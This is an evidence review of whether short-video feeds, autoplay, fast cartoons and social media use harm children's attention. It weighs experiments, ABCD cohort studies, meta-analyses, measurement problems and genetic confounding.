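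Ofcom's *Does autoplay distort what we watch online?* (2023) tested how much an automatic default changes people's choices. In the trial, 2,800 adults used a mock-up video service that showed a warning before potentially harmful clips. Just under 25% skipped the clip when they had to click either to watch or to skip, compared with 16% when it would play automatically after five seconds and 48% when it would be skipped automatically after five seconds.

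Autoplay had the weaker effect of the two, and half of the people who watched under autoplay clicked play without waiting. The article suggests that a default works best when it agrees with the message on the screen, and playing a clip straight after a warning about it conflicts with that warning. An ordinary feed has no warning, so autoplay may have a stronger effect there, but this is a guess because the trial did not measure how long people kept watching.

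TikTok is slightly different because the viewer swipes between clips, but many of those swipes seem to involve little thought. *Seeing Your Mindless Face* (2026) reports an experiment that showed people a live image of their own face while they scrolled through short videos. The image helped them stop without the app blocking anything. It would have made little difference if people were already deciding at each swipe whether to continue.

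### Fast cartoons

Sudden cuts and noises attract attention automatically. According to the "overstimulation hypothesis", processing them uses up mental resources that a child needs for the next task, or accustoms the child to a level of excitement that ordinary life can't match.

The best-known test is a 2011 experiment by the psychologists Angeline Lillard and Jennifer Peterson. *The immediate impacts of TV programs on preschoolers' executive functions and attention* (Arian Namazi and Sadeghi, 2024) reviews it along with 14 other papers. In the experiment, 60 four-year-olds spent nine minutes watching a fast cartoon (SpongeBob SquarePants), watching a slow one (Caillou), or drawing. They then moved discs between pegs according to rules, followed instructions such as touching their toes when told to touch their head, repeated digits backwards, and tried to wait for a treat. The children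 who had watched SpongeBob did notably worse than both other groups.

The two cartoons differ in fantasy as well as speed. SpongeBob is a talking sponge who lives under the sea, while Caillou is a small boy who does ordinary things. Lillard and other colleagues later tried to separate the two factors by showing 80 four-year-olds one of four cartoons: fast and fantastical, fast and realistic, slow and fantastical, or slow and realistic. Speed made no difference to the children's executive function, but those who had watched fantastical cartoons did worse. Fan and colleagues used the same design with 218 children aged 4 to 7 and found the same pattern.

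Cartoons can also differ in plot and humour, so other researchers kept the story the same and changed only the editing. Kostyrka-Allchorne and colleagues showed 70 children aged 2 to 4½ either a fast or a slow edit of a four-minute video of someone reading a story. Children who saw the fast version switched between toys more often afterwards. In a similar study of 37 children by Cooper and colleagues, the fast version made four-year-olds worse at shifting their attention to a signal but six-year-olds better at it. Anderson and colleagues showed four-year-olds 40 minutes of Sesame Street in a fast or slow edit and found no clear effect.

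Experiments in this area have had inconsistent results, so it helps to pool them in a meta-analysis. Dolan (2025), in *Fantastical content, not editing speed, depletes children’s cognitive resources*, reports one by Ashley Hinten, Damian Scarf and Kana Imuta. Across 19 studies with 1,431 children, editing speed had no statistically significant overall effect on performance. Across 16 studies with 1,297 children, fantastical content caused a moderate drop in performance, which the researchers think is short-lived. They suggest that children have to work harder to make sense of impossible events but are already used to quick cuts.

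This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that fast editing by itself exhausts children. It doesn't rule out some harm, because the speed experiments showed worse results for attention and impulse control than for planning and problem-solving. The fantasy result is also uncertain, because studies disagreed widely. In one study of 187 children, those who had watched fantastical stories showed better impulse control. If the fantasy effect is real, it may apply to some AI-made YouTube videos, such as those in which horses hatch from eggs, but none of these experiments tested such videos.

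A fast cartoon such as SpongeBob may change shot every few seconds, but it still tells a story. A short-video feed may go from a football trick to a cake to a joke about teachers within a minute, and the cartoon experiments provide little evidence about how such changes of subject affect children.

### Switching between short clips

When someone changes tasks, part of their attention may stay on the previous one. Psychologists call this "attention residue". A child who watches 30 unrelated clips before starting homework has changed subject 30 times, and may still be thinking about some of those clips.

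Several experiments have looked for this by testing prospective memory, which is the ability to remember to do a planned task while busy with something else. A child uses it to remember to hand in a form after lunch. It depends on attention but isn't the same as sustained attention.

In *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions*, Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues (2023) tested 60 adults aged 19 to 34. Participants saw strings of letters and pressed one key for a real word and another for a made-up one. They also had to remember to press a special key whenever one of three colour words appeared. Halfway through, they took a ten-minute break. Some scrolled through their own TikTok feed, some through their own Twitter feed, some watched one ten-minute YouTube video from a choice of ten, and some rested without a screen.

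The TikTok group responded correctly to 80% of the colour words before the break and 49% after it, while the other three groups showed no significant drop. The TikTok group was still just as good at telling real words from made-up ones, so they had trouble remembering the extra task of responding to colour words, rather than simply becoming tired or careless.

Chiossi and colleagues suspect that the combination of video and quick switching caused TikTok's effect, because Twitter had quick switching but little video, and the YouTube condition had video without the switching. This is reasonable, but the TikTok group had only 15 people. They also already favoured TikTok, because the researchers assigned people either to rest or to the app they used most, so that nobody would have an unfamiliar feed. People who favour TikTok may react differently from others. The Twitter feeds were also personalised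 and did no measurable harm, so a personalised feed doesn't seem to be enough to cause the problem, though it could have made TikTok's effect worse.

*Context-switching in short-form videos* (Barton and Smyth, 2025) varied how much people switched between videos. The 45 participants either switched between short videos as much as they liked, switched a limited amount, or watched no short videos. Prospective memory got worse after unlimited switching and, oddly, better after limited switching. The improvement may reflect practice at the test or the small sample. Still, both video groups watched short videos, so the difference between them suggests that switching is the problem.

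The drop that Chiossi and colleagues found is probably larger than the typical effect. Zhai, Guo and Wang (2026), in *The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory*, had college students in China watch either 40 minutes of short videos that their usual app recommended or 40 minutes of long videos that they chose themselves. Among the 106 students in the analysis, the short-video group later remembered what they had intended to do 47% of the time and the long-video group 62%, a medium-sized difference of about half a standard deviation. However, each student had only four chances to remember. The students also did not take the test before watching, so the groups may already have differed somewhat.

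The results don't fit the attention-residue explanation very well. Zhai and colleagues expected short videos to hurt performance only when people had to keep watching for a cue that was hard to notice, but the gap was about the same for an easy cue, a word in red. In a second experiment with a single cue word, the scores were 51% and 60%, a difference that could be chance. Zhai and colleagues take this to mean that a simpler task protects people, but an experiment with only 64 students could easily have missed a real effect.

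Switching may also make it harder to learn from a video. Petrova (2026), in *Neuroscientists shed light on the illusion of learning from short videos*, describes three experiments that Meiting Wei, Guang-Heng Dong and colleagues published in Communications Psychology. The researchers took ten minutes of a travel documentary and made a second version from five to seven short clips of related footage, separated by filler such as silent drone shots. Both versions had the same number of spoken words and the same amount of factual information.

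In the first experiment, 180 college students thought they were relaxing, then took a surprise quiz. Those who had seen the short clips scored lower. In the second, 185 students knew there would be a test, and the short-clip group still did worse. By the next day, they had also forgotten a larger share of what they had learned. In the third, another 59 people watched in a brain scanner. Brain activity was more alike among viewers of the continuous film in areas involved in directing attention and following events over time, and more alike among viewers of the clips in areas that react to sudden changes.

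Everyone in a group saw the same material and nobody could swipe, so neither personalisation nor swiping can explain the result. The clips also changed slowly by TikTok standards. Participants saw five to seven in ten minutes, so each lasted at most about two minutes, including filler, whereas *Seeing Your Mindless Face* puts the typical short video at 20 to 40 seconds. A real feed might therefore do more damage. However, a continuous film has a story that helps people remember facts, and cutting the film up removes it. The lower scores may be due more to the loss of the story than to any harm to the viewer's attention. Petrova (2026), in *Brain scans shed light on how short videos impair memory*, reports a similar experiment in which people also recalled less from fragmented videos than from one continuous video.

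These experiments give fairly good evidence that flicking through short clips can disrupt what adults do next. A child who scrolls for ten minutes during homework may well return to it in a worse state than one who stares out of the window. But none of the switching experiments tested children, whose attention is less mature, or checked how long the disruption lasts.

### Unpredictable rewards and habit

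The third theory starts from how people and animals learn what is worth doing. In the simplest model of reward learning, a child has an expectation of how good the next clip will be and adjusts it after each one:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (reward − old expectation)

The part in brackets, called the prediction error, is how much better or worse the clip was than expected. Suppose a child rates clips from 0 to 1, expects 0.5, and has a learning rate of 0.2. A clip rated 1 raises the expectation to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If the next clip is rated 0, the expectation drops only to 0.48, so the child has almost as much reason to swipe as before the two clips.

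Unpredictable rewards may also make the habit hard to break. When animals get food after an unpredictable number of lever presses, they tend to keep pressing long after the food stops, because they are used to pressing without result. A child used to sitting through several dull clips before a good one has a similar reason to keep watching. The habit probably affects attention by interrupting it, as when a child thinks of the phone as soon as homework gets boring.

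Personal selection matters more here than in the other three routes, but its effect is not entirely obvious. It raises the average quality of the clips, which makes swiping more rewarding. The surprise, though, comes from variation between clips, which a random feed also has plenty of. A recommendation system that always chose perfectly would remove the surprise, even if children would presumably still find the feed very hard to stop watching.

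The best-known evidence on personalised clips is a 2021 brain-imaging study by Su and colleagues. *A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies* lists 30 participants for the study, all TikTok users, with an average age of 23.7. In the scanner, they watched videos that TikTok had recommended to their own accounts and videos that it recommends to new users, none of which they had seen before. The personalised videos produced more activity in parts of the default mode network, a set of brain areas whose functions include thinking about oneself. They also produced more activity in the ventral tegmental area, a small region deep in the brain that contains many of its dopamine-releasing cells.

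Dopamine is a chemical that brain cells use to signal to each other, and it plays an important part in reward learning. Su and colleagues did not measure it, although their study has been used to support the popular claim that TikTok gives children "dopamine hits". Their scanner detected changes in blood oxygen, which show roughly where the brain is working harder but not which chemicals are involved. The ventral tegmental area also contains cells besides those that release dopamine, and it responds to many enjoyable things, including food and music. The study shows that people's brains respond differently to videos chosen for them, as one would expect if they liked those videos more.

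The study by Su and colleagues shows even less about addiction. It compared adults' brain responses to two sets of clips watched in a scanner, which can't reveal whether months of TikTok had changed their brains. Later reviews have nevertheless used the finding to make claims about addiction that it can't support. *Influencing factors of short-form video addiction among Chinese university students* cites it for the claim that personalised videos trigger "dopaminergic pathways" and lead to addiction. *Research Insights on 'Problematic Use of Short Video'* attributes high activity in the ventral tegmental area to "problematic" users and says that long-term activation can make people crave short videos.

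In *Medial prefrontal cortex and anteromedial thalamus interaction regulates goal-directed behavior*, another team also showed people clips that TikTok had suggested for them and clips assembled at random. They report that the suggested clips activated several brain areas involved in motivation and attention, but that the random clips activated similar areas. The paper also deals with dopamine cells, but its human experiment again measured only blood oxygen. Setionago (2026), in *Short-video viewing temporarily shuts down cognitive control networks, study finds*, reported that watching preferred short videos may quieten areas involved in self-control, and that this could be linked to glutamate, a different brain chemical from dopamine. But Su and colleagues found more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, also involved in self-control, when people watched personalised clips. The two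 studies may have made different comparisons, but their differing results are a good reason not to base a theory of children's self-control on brain scans of adults.

Reward learning is still a plausible explanation for why people keep swiping, but none of these imaging studies tested it properly. A proper test would need to vary how unpredictable a feed is, keep its average quality the same, and measure how often children reach for it while doing something else.

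### Displacement of sleep, play, reading and talk

The simplest route is the displacement of other activities, which would affect attention even if the videos themselves were harmless. A child who stays up watching is tired at school the next day, and tired children concentrate less well. A child who scrolls instead of reading a book misses practice at following one thing for a long time. Younger children may lose more from missing conversation, since adults help them focus by talking about what the adult and child are both looking at.

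Hiniker and colleagues compared how children aged 4 to 6 and their parents talked during two playroom sessions, one with ordinary toys such as Lego, crayons and dolls, and one with the child's favourite tablet games. Hiniker reports in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center article that the children talked to their parents more with the toys and were more likely to answer them. With the tablet, the children more often played alone, trailed off mid-sentence or ignored what their parent said. The parents also joined in less and sometimes wandered off.

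The type of app made a big difference. Games that required constant responses cut into conversation, while drawing apps and games that went at the child's own pace left room for it. It is hard to say where a video feed would fall, because it doesn't require constant tapping but also doesn't pause while a child talks. The experiment also compared a tablet with a roomful of toys and an available parent, which is not always what a tablet replaces at home. If a parent is cooking dinner and the alternative is television, the tablet may reduce conversation very little.

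Much of the additional time young American children spend on short video may have come from traditional television, since the Common Sense Media census found little change in their total screen time. Replacing television with short video could still affect their attention through switching or habit, but it is not a good example of screens taking time from sleep and play.

Heavy users, however, very likely lose time for other things. In the British tracking study, the quarter of 8-to-14-year-olds who spent the most time online averaged 6 hours 42 minutes a day. On a school day with six and a half hours at school and nine and a half hours of sleep, that would leave about 1 hour 20 minutes for meals, travel, homework and everything else. Some of these children may have had more time than this, because the average includes weekends and some were presumably online on the bus or while eating.

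Autoplay lengthens viewing, which makes it more likely to displace sleep and other activities. If it kept a child up for an extra 20 minutes on each of five school nights, the child would lose an hour and 40 minutes of sleep a week. However, *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* does not report whether people spent the 21 minutes a day they saved with autoplay off on sleep or on something else, such as TikTok. A gripping novel can also keep a child awake, so displacement doesn't depend on personalisation, although a feed tailored to the child's tastes may be especially likely to cause it.

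### Could short effects add up?

Even if ten minutes of scrolling makes a child forgetful for the next ten, this doesn't show that years of scrolling will damage their attention. Something else would have to turn the short-term effect into a lasting one. For example, a child who is often distracted during homework might get less practice at concentrating, or a habit of checking the phone might become so strong that long tasks feel unbearable.

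Repetition could also make the effects smaller. Hinten and colleagues suggest that children cope well with fast editing because they have seen so much of it. If children also get used to switching between clips, tests on new TikTok users would overstate the effect on regular ones. The participants in the study by Chiossi and colleagues already used TikTok and were still affected, which suggests that adults, at least, don't become immune.

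Experiments that last longer than one session are rare. *Fast-paced and violent media exposure are positively associated with ADHD and impulsivity* mentions an older one that did, in which some children watched a slow television programme, some watched a fast one, and a control group watched neither. After two weeks, the children who watched the slow programme showed better mood and concentration than both other groups. Since they also did better than the control group, the result looks more like a benefit of the slow programme than harm from the fast one. Nobody can randomly assign children to ten years with or without a feed, so evidence on lasting change has to come mainly from surveys and studies that follow the same children as they grow up.

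## Do children who use these feeds more pay attention less well?

On average, children who use social media and short-form video heavily have more inattention symptoms than other children. The difference is small in studies that follow the same children for years, and larger in one-time surveys. It is much less certain that social media causes the difference, and there is almost no evidence on whether personalised recommendation does.

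Much of the long-term evidence comes from one group of children. Between 2016 and 2018, the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study recruited nearly 12,000 Americans aged about 10, and it has tested and questioned them regularly since. Several teams have analysed its data, so their results are not independent. If one of the study's questions was badly worded, the mistake affects all of them.

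### Four years of social media use

Samson Nivins, Torkel Klingberg and colleagues published the most relevant of these analyses in December 2025. Karolinska Institutet's *Using social media may impair children's attention* (2025) reports that the team followed 8,324 of the children for four years from about age 10. The children estimated how many hours they spent on social media, on television and videos, and on video games. Their parents rated their inattention symptoms and their hyperactive or impulsive behaviour.

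Inattention symptoms gradually increased among children who spent a lot of time on social media. Watching television or videos and playing games were not linked to this increase. Hyperactive and impulsive behaviour did not increase with social media use, and it fell over time among children who played more games or watched more television.

Contemporary Pediatrics' *Social media use linked to rising inattentive ADHD symptoms in children* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.03 a year for the extra rise in inattention symptoms and 0.15 for average social media use. Figures like these are usually in standard deviations. A gap of 0.15 standard deviations between two groups of children would be smaller than what researchers conventionally call a small effect, and a teacher could not spot it in one child.

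The researchers adjusted for age, sex, family income and education, study site, and a score for each child's genetic risk of ADHD. Contemporary Pediatrics does not list sleep, low mood or parental supervision among the adjustments, and all three could plausibly affect both phone use and concentration. The rise in combined inattention and hyperactivity associated with social media use seems to have been smaller in children with a higher genetic risk of ADHD, who might have been expected to be more vulnerable.

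Nivins and colleagues also tested the reverse direction and found that children who already had inattention symptoms did not go on to use social media more. This makes the study considerably more convincing than a single survey, because it counts against one of the most obvious alternative explanations. But Contemporary Pediatrics goes too far in saying that the data indicated a causal effect, because a third factor, such as worsening sleep, could raise social media use first and inattention later.

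### What counted as social media

The social media category included Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Facebook, Twitter and Messenger. YouTube was in the television and video category, and Klingberg and Sauce (2026) give it as their example of that category in *Social media, not gaming, tied to rising attention problems in teens*.

| Category | Examples | Personalised feed? | Messages through the day? | Rising inattention? |
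|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, Messenger | On most, but not the main use of Messenger | Yes | Yes, slightly |
| Television and video | Broadcast television, YouTube | On YouTube | Few | No |
| Video games | Console, computer and phone games | Rarely | Some | No |

The study therefore can't isolate the effect of recommendation. YouTube relies heavily on personalised recommendations, while Messenger is mainly for talking to people the child already knows. If a personalised feed were enough to make children inattentive, we would expect some sign of it in the video category, but there was none.

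This is only weak evidence that recommendation is harmless. The study counted hours of YouTube and broadcast television together, which may have hidden an effect of YouTube. YouTube Shorts also did not exist until 2020, two to four years after the children joined the study, so for much of the follow-up YouTube meant longer, slower videos.

Klingberg's explanation concerns messages and notifications more than feeds. They interrupt children all day, and merely wondering whether a message has arrived can distract a child. Gaming happens in limited sessions and requires a player to concentrate on one thing. If this explanation is right, a busy group chat could be worse for a child's attention than an hour of recommended videos. But the researchers did not measure notifications, and Klingberg and Sauce call the explanation an educated guess.

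They are less cautious in saying that the results rule out any general harm from screens and the popular idea that all digital media produce "dopamine hits" that damage attention. The study doesn't support such definite conclusions, because it didn't measure dopamine or what children did with each medium, and children's rough estimates of their own hours could easily hide a weak effect.

### How a small shift adds up

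Klingberg and Sauce accept that the effect is too small to push a child with normal attention into the range for ADHD. They argue that it still matters, because a small shift in every child's attention would move many borderline children into that range.

If 5% of children lie above a cut-off on a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations towards the cut-off raises that to 6.1%, or about 11 more children in every 1,000. The shift reduces the distance from the average to the cut-off from 1.645 standard deviations to 1.545. The new cases were all just below the cut-off before, and their attention is only slightly worse than it was.

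Klingberg and Sauce estimate that one extra hour of social media a day across the whole population would increase ADHD diagnoses by about 30%, though they call this a simplification. They don't show the calculation, but other figures give a similar result. Contemporary Pediatrics reports that 11.3% of American children had ADHD in 2020 to 2022. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.15 standard deviations would raise this to 14.4%, an increase of 28%.

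The same arithmetic predicts a much larger past rise in ADHD than the one recorded. ADHD rates rose from 9.5% in 2003–2007 to 11.3% in 2020–2022. A 30% increase on 9.5% would be 12.4%, so one extra hour of social media a day would more than account for the rise. Klingberg and Sauce say that teenagers' social media use has gone from almost nothing to around five hours a day. If each of those hours had shifted scores by 0.15 standard deviations, the rate would now be about 29%.

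The comparison is not entirely fair, because the national figures include children as young as five, most of whom use little social media. Even so, the estimate is probably too high. Perhaps the first hour matters much more than the fifth, or part of the link in the data is not causal. Diagnoses also depend on awareness, access to doctors and how schools respond to restless children, so they are a poor measure of how well children concentrate.

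### Test scores from the same children

In October 2025, Jason Nagata and colleagues published a study in the medical journal JAMA that analysed test scores, instead of parents' ratings, from 6,554 children in the ABCD Study. *Higher social media engagement linked to reduced performance on cognitive assessments* (Petrova, 2025) describes the three groups they compared. About 58% of the children used little or no social media over two years. About 37% started with low use that rose to an average of 1.3 hours a day, and for 6% it rose to more than three hours.

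The table shows how far each group of users scored below the children who used little or none. The figures come from HealthDay's *Increasing social media use in early teen years tied to cognitive performance* (2025), except for the last two rows, which come from Petrova.

| Test | Low but rising use | High and rising use |
|---|---|---|
| Reading words aloud | −1.39 | −1.68 |
| Remembering a sequence of pictures | −2.03 | −4.51 |
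| Matching words to pictures | −2.09 | −3.85 |
| Overall score | −0.85 | −1.76 |
| Attention and resisting distraction | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Processing speed | No significant difference | No significant difference |

These tests usually have an average score of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the largest gap, for remembering pictures, is about 0.3 standard deviations. The overall gap for the heaviest users is about 0.1 standard deviations.

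The attention test showed no significant difference. In this test, called the Flanker, a child says which way the middle arrow in a row is pointing and ignores the arrows beside it. It takes only a few minutes, so it could miss a child who starts well but loses focus after 15 minutes. Still, if social media had badly damaged these children's ability to ignore distractions, the damage should have shown up in their Flanker results.

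The gaps in reading and vocabulary fit better with displacement. A child who scrolls instead of reading will learn fewer words, even if their attention is good. Petrova reports that Sheri Madigan and colleagues made a similar argument in an editorial published with the study.

Two professors gave opposing views in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to research letter on social media use trajectories* (2025). Victoria Goodyear, who studies young people's health, thought the findings were consistent with other research on academic achievement, and found it interesting that even fairly low use was linked to lower scores. Chris Ferguson, a psychologist, said the effects were so small that they were probably statistical noise. Noise seems unlikely to explain several gaps that all point the same way in a sample of this size. A more serious concern is that children who avoid social media may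 differ from the others in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

A later paper by the same team, *Associations of adolescent social media use trajectories with spatial and verbal memory* (Nagata, Wong and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to suspect this. It looked at 7,528 children in the same study and adjusted for each child's scores on the same tests two years earlier. In one test, the children heard a list of 15 words five times and recalled as many as they could each time, for a maximum score of 75. Compared with children with little or no social media use, the heaviest users recalled 1.9 fewer words in total, a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations, and moderate users recalled 1.4 fewer.

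By age 13, the heaviest users spent 3.1 hours a day on social media and the moderate users 0.8 hours. The heaviest users spent nearly four times as long, but their gap in memory scores was only about 1.4 times as large. If each hour on social media harmed memory, they should have done much worse than the moderate users. The result looks more like a difference between the kinds of children who do and don't have social media at that age, though a harm that comes mostly from the first hour would also fit. On the picture test in the JAMA study, the gap matched use more closely and was more than twice as large for heavy users as for moderate users.

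All these tests took place between 2016 and 2020, when far fewer children used short-video feeds, so they are better evidence about early Instagram and Snapchat than about the TikTok children use today.

### Surveys of short-video users

Surveys about short-form video study the right kind of service, but most question people only once. *Taming the endless scroll* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies of people aged 25 or under and found that 88% were cross-sectional. Three-quarters of the studies came from China, and more than half looked only at TikTok or its Chinese version, Douyin. None used phone or app records to measure viewing.

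Heavy short-video use was associated with a small to moderate increase in inattention (a coefficient of about 0.30). "Heavy" typically meant four or more hours a day, although individual studies set the threshold for excessive use at anywhere from two to seven hours. Ebster and colleagues also report links with anxiety and depression.

They rated their confidence in the evidence with GRADE, a system medical researchers use to judge how far they can trust a finding. They rated 12 studies "low" and 30 "very low". GRADE starts all observational studies at "low", so that rating alone doesn't mean a study was bad. The studies rated "very low" dropped a level for problems such as small samples, inconsistent results or indirect measures of short-video use.

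One of the 42 studies, unusually, surveyed primary-school children. Among 1,052 pupils in Shenzhen, China, it found that those who watched more short videos had poorer attention and lower grades. Ebster and colleagues give a coefficient of −0.25 for this link in one passage and a very small one, −0.07, for viewing and attention in another. The figures may differ because they come from models that adjust for different things.

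The Shenzhen pupils' attention was even worse if their parents also binge-watched short videos. Parents absorbed in their phones may talk less with their children, and families who scroll a lot may also have later bedtimes or fewer books. The survey can't separate these explanations from an effect of the videos, but it suggests that a child's own viewing isn't the only factor in their attention.

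*Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (Nguyen et al., 2025) pooled 71 studies with 98,299 people, both young people and adults. People who watched more short videos tended to have poorer attention (r = −0.38) and weaker impulse control (r = −0.41). Squaring the first correlation shows that short-video use accounts statistically for about 14% of the variation in attention, far more than the ABCD results would suggest.

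Short videos may be worse for attention than the older mix of social media that the ABCD children used. But one-time surveys could also produce a gap of this size, because their correlations reflect every reason distractible people watch more videos. It is hard to say how much each explanation contributes, because the attention findings in the review by Ebster and colleagues did not come from studies that followed short-video users over time.

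A few surveys look more directly at recommendation. Ebster and colleagues describe one that measured both how long 822 Chinese pupils watched and how much they relied on the app's personalised feed. Pupils who relied on the feed more had slightly weaker working memory (−0.15) and verbal ability (−0.11), and the drop in grades was steepest among 12- and 13-year-olds. Personalised selection may do some harm of its own, or children with weaker executive function may rely on the feed more because searching for a video takes more effort and planning than accepting the next one.

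*Algorithmic short-video music consumption and academic related functions* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 820 Chinese university students three times, about six weeks apart. It asked how often they kept watching short videos because of the music, and how often they moved on to more music clips that the app recommended. Students with higher scores later rated their own attention as somewhat worse (−0.17 over the first interval and −0.12 over the second). Repeated surveys give better evidence about the order of events than a single survey, but the participants were adults. The score also mixes a liking for music clips with the influence of recommendation, so a low-scoring student might just prefer silent videos.

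### When the measure of use includes the harm

Many short-video studies measure "addiction" rather than hours of viewing. Ebster and colleagues counted 15 questionnaires for it. One has a question about staying up late to watch, another about putting off schoolwork, and a third about considering cutting back on work or study to spend more time on TikTok.

These questions are reasonable for finding people who need help, but a distractible child puts off homework with or without TikTok. Part of the link between these scores and inattention therefore comes from measuring the same behaviour twice.

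In one study cited by Ebster and colleagues, researchers asked 249 middle-school pupils how much they used TikTok and how often their use got in the way of things they meant to do. Putting off bedtime correlated much more strongly with this interference (0.53) than with time or frequency of use (0.28). Among 222 university students, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.06. A researcher who reported only the results for interference could therefore make TikTok look much more harmful than one who reported only the results for time or frequency of use.

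The addiction label can also cover children who don't have a problem. One study in the review classed anyone who watched for one to two hours a day as mildly addicted, whether or not they found it hard to stop. A child who watched football clips for 75 minutes a day after finishing all their homework would count as mildly addicted.

*Time Out*, a review of measures of social media use other than time spent, found two studies that linked problematic use to ADHD symptoms, but too little evidence to say whether general use is linked to them. Two studies are too few to settle the matter, but one would expect this pattern if the questionnaires themselves created part of the link.

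### Does inattention come first?

Distractible children have an obvious reason to like short videos. Unlike homework, each clip is over before it gets boring, and nobody tells the child off for switching to another.

Researchers who survey people only once have to assume either that attention problems lead to problematic media use or that the use leads to the attention problems. *The association between ADHD symptoms and different dimensions of problematic use* analysed a survey of 3,568 Norwegian students with an average age of 17, and treated ADHD symptoms as the predictor and problematic social media use as the outcome. Another team could swap the two and find much the same correlation. Ebster and colleagues include a study of 563 Chinese students that also treats inattention as the starting point, leading to boredom and then to problematic short-video use.

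Following children over time helps, but the results don't all agree with those of Nivins and colleagues. Thorell, Burén and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal associations between digital media use and ADHD symptoms*, reviewed 28 longitudinal studies of gaming and social media and found evidence that digital media use predicted later ADHD symptoms and that ADHD symptoms predicted later digital media use.

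The link can also shrink a good deal once earlier symptoms are taken into account. In *Association of screen time with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder symptoms and their development*, total screen time had a coefficient of 0.109 for ADHD symptoms at the start of the study. For symptoms two years later, after adjustment for those the children already had, the coefficient was 0.032, less than a third as large.

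Nagata and colleagues revisited the question in July 2026, using up to five annual assessments of 11,286 ABCD participants to compare each adolescent with themselves over time. According to Psychiatric News' *Problematic Social Media Use Associated With ADHD*, an increase in problematic social media use predicted more parent-rated ADHD symptoms the next year, but only from ages 14 to 16. Between ages 14 and 15, more ADHD symptoms also predicted more problematic use a year later.

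HealthDay's *Problematic social media use linked to worsening of ADHD symptoms* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.08 from problematic use to later symptoms in each of the last two intervals, with a stronger link in boys. The effect is small, but it deserves more weight than a larger number from a single survey because a one-year change within the same person is a demanding test.

The study measured problematic use, which makes its results harder to interpret. The Washington Post's *New study links ADHD symptoms in boys and addictive social media use* reports that about 18% of the young people said they used social media to forget their problems, and about 15% said they had tried to use it less and failed. A child going through a bad year might say yes to both and also struggle to concentrate, even if social media caused neither the bad year nor the trouble concentrating.

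The best argument for a causal effect is a plausible sequence of events. Another longitudinal study, *Screen time, impulsivity, neuropsychological functions and their relationship to growth*, found that social media use predicted later ADHD symptoms more consistently than other kinds of screen use. In its model, more social media use leads to more difficulty stopping an automatic response, then to more impulsive behaviour, and then to more ADHD symptoms in the same year and the next. However, the study linked social media use to difficulty stopping a response only within the same year, so it is uncertain which came first.

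A distractible child may well watch more and become a little more distractible from watching. In that case, the correlation found in a single survey combines both effects and so overstates the effect of watching.

### How good are the reports?

Most people can't accurately say how long they spend on their phones. Nagata, Wong and colleagues cite a comparison of the screen time that ABCD children reported with the use an app recorded on their phones. The correlation was 0.49, so the two measures shared only about a quarter of their variation.

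People often take this as a reason to dismiss the studies, but random mistakes usually make a real link look weaker. If children's errors have nothing to do with their attention, and the app's record is correct, then:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × 0.49

An observed correlation of 0.05 would then reflect a true one of about 0.10. By this reasoning, the small links in the ABCD data may be underestimates.

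The errors may not be random, though. A child who is easily distracted may lose track of time and report too few hours, or may report too many hours because they have heard so many complaints about the phone. The problem is worse when the same person rates both their viewing and their attention, since a low mood can affect both answers.

The ABCD Study partly avoids this by asking children about their use and parents about the children's symptoms. But the use itself can affect how parents rate attention. A boy who doesn't answer his mother because he is reading messages may seem inattentive to her, although he is concentrating on the messages. When Nagata and colleagues repeated their 2026 analysis with the adolescents' own ratings of their ADHD symptoms, changes in problematic use no longer predicted changes in symptoms.

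Teenagers may not notice that their concentration is slipping, or their parents may be describing their own annoyance with the phone rather than the child's attention. The result makes it harder to treat parents' ratings as a direct measure of how social media affects attention. Teachers' ratings would help, since many teachers see children for hours when they aren't holding a phone.

### Could shared genes explain the link?

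Parents pass on genes that influence how easily their children get distracted, and some of the same genes may influence how much children like screens. If so, screen time and inattention would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

*Shared Genetic Risk in the Association of Screen Time With Psychiatric Problems* (Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2023) examined 4,262 children of European ancestry in the ABCD study. Children who reported more screen time at about age 10 had more attention problems a year later. Each additional standard deviation of screen time was associated with attention problems 0.10 standard deviations higher.

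Zhang and colleagues first adjusted for polygenic scores, which add up the tiny effects of many common genetic differences. This explained only about 10% of the link. But polygenic scores capture only a small part of what children inherit, so the researchers also estimated the effect of adjusting for all the inherited influence, using two estimates of its size.

| How the model accounted for genes | Effect on the link between screen time and attention problems |
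|---|---|
| Polygenic scores alone | About 10% explained |
| Scores scaled up to the influence of common genetic differences | Much of it explained; the remainder was not statistically significant |
| Scores scaled up to the larger influence estimated from twins | Fully explained |

A little arithmetic shows why this is possible. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences. The contribution of shared genes to a correlation is:

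√(heritability of screen time) × √(heritability of attention problems) × genetic correlation

The genetic correlation measures how far the same genetic differences influence both traits. Zhang and colleagues' twin study estimated heritability at 0.58 for screen time and 0.88 for attention problems, and the square roots of these multiply to about 0.71. A genetic correlation of only 0.14 would therefore be enough to produce the whole observed correlation of 0.10.

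Nivins and colleagues adjusted for a polygenic score and found that the link with social media remained. But in Zhang and colleagues' data, the same kind of adjustment missed most of the genetic influence, which is a serious problem for the Nivins result.

But the genetic study also has weaknesses. It measured total screen time, not social media use, and did not track how symptoms grew over several years. Twin studies may overestimate heritability. The lower estimate of heritability for screen time, 0.08, was so imprecise that the true value could be zero. The result also depends on who reports the screen time. When Zhang and colleagues used parents' reports instead of children's, genes explained about 46% of the link in the middle version of the model.

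The commentary *Relationships between screen time and childhood attention deficit hyperactivity disorder* draws the stronger conclusion that ADHD leads to screen time rather than the reverse. It bases this on the finding that children with a higher genetic risk of ADHD spend more time on screens, which can't change the genes a child was born with. This supports the claim that ADHD leads to screen time, but it doesn't show that screens have no effect on these children afterwards. Similarly, people with a family history of heavy drinking drink more on average, and alcohol still harms them.

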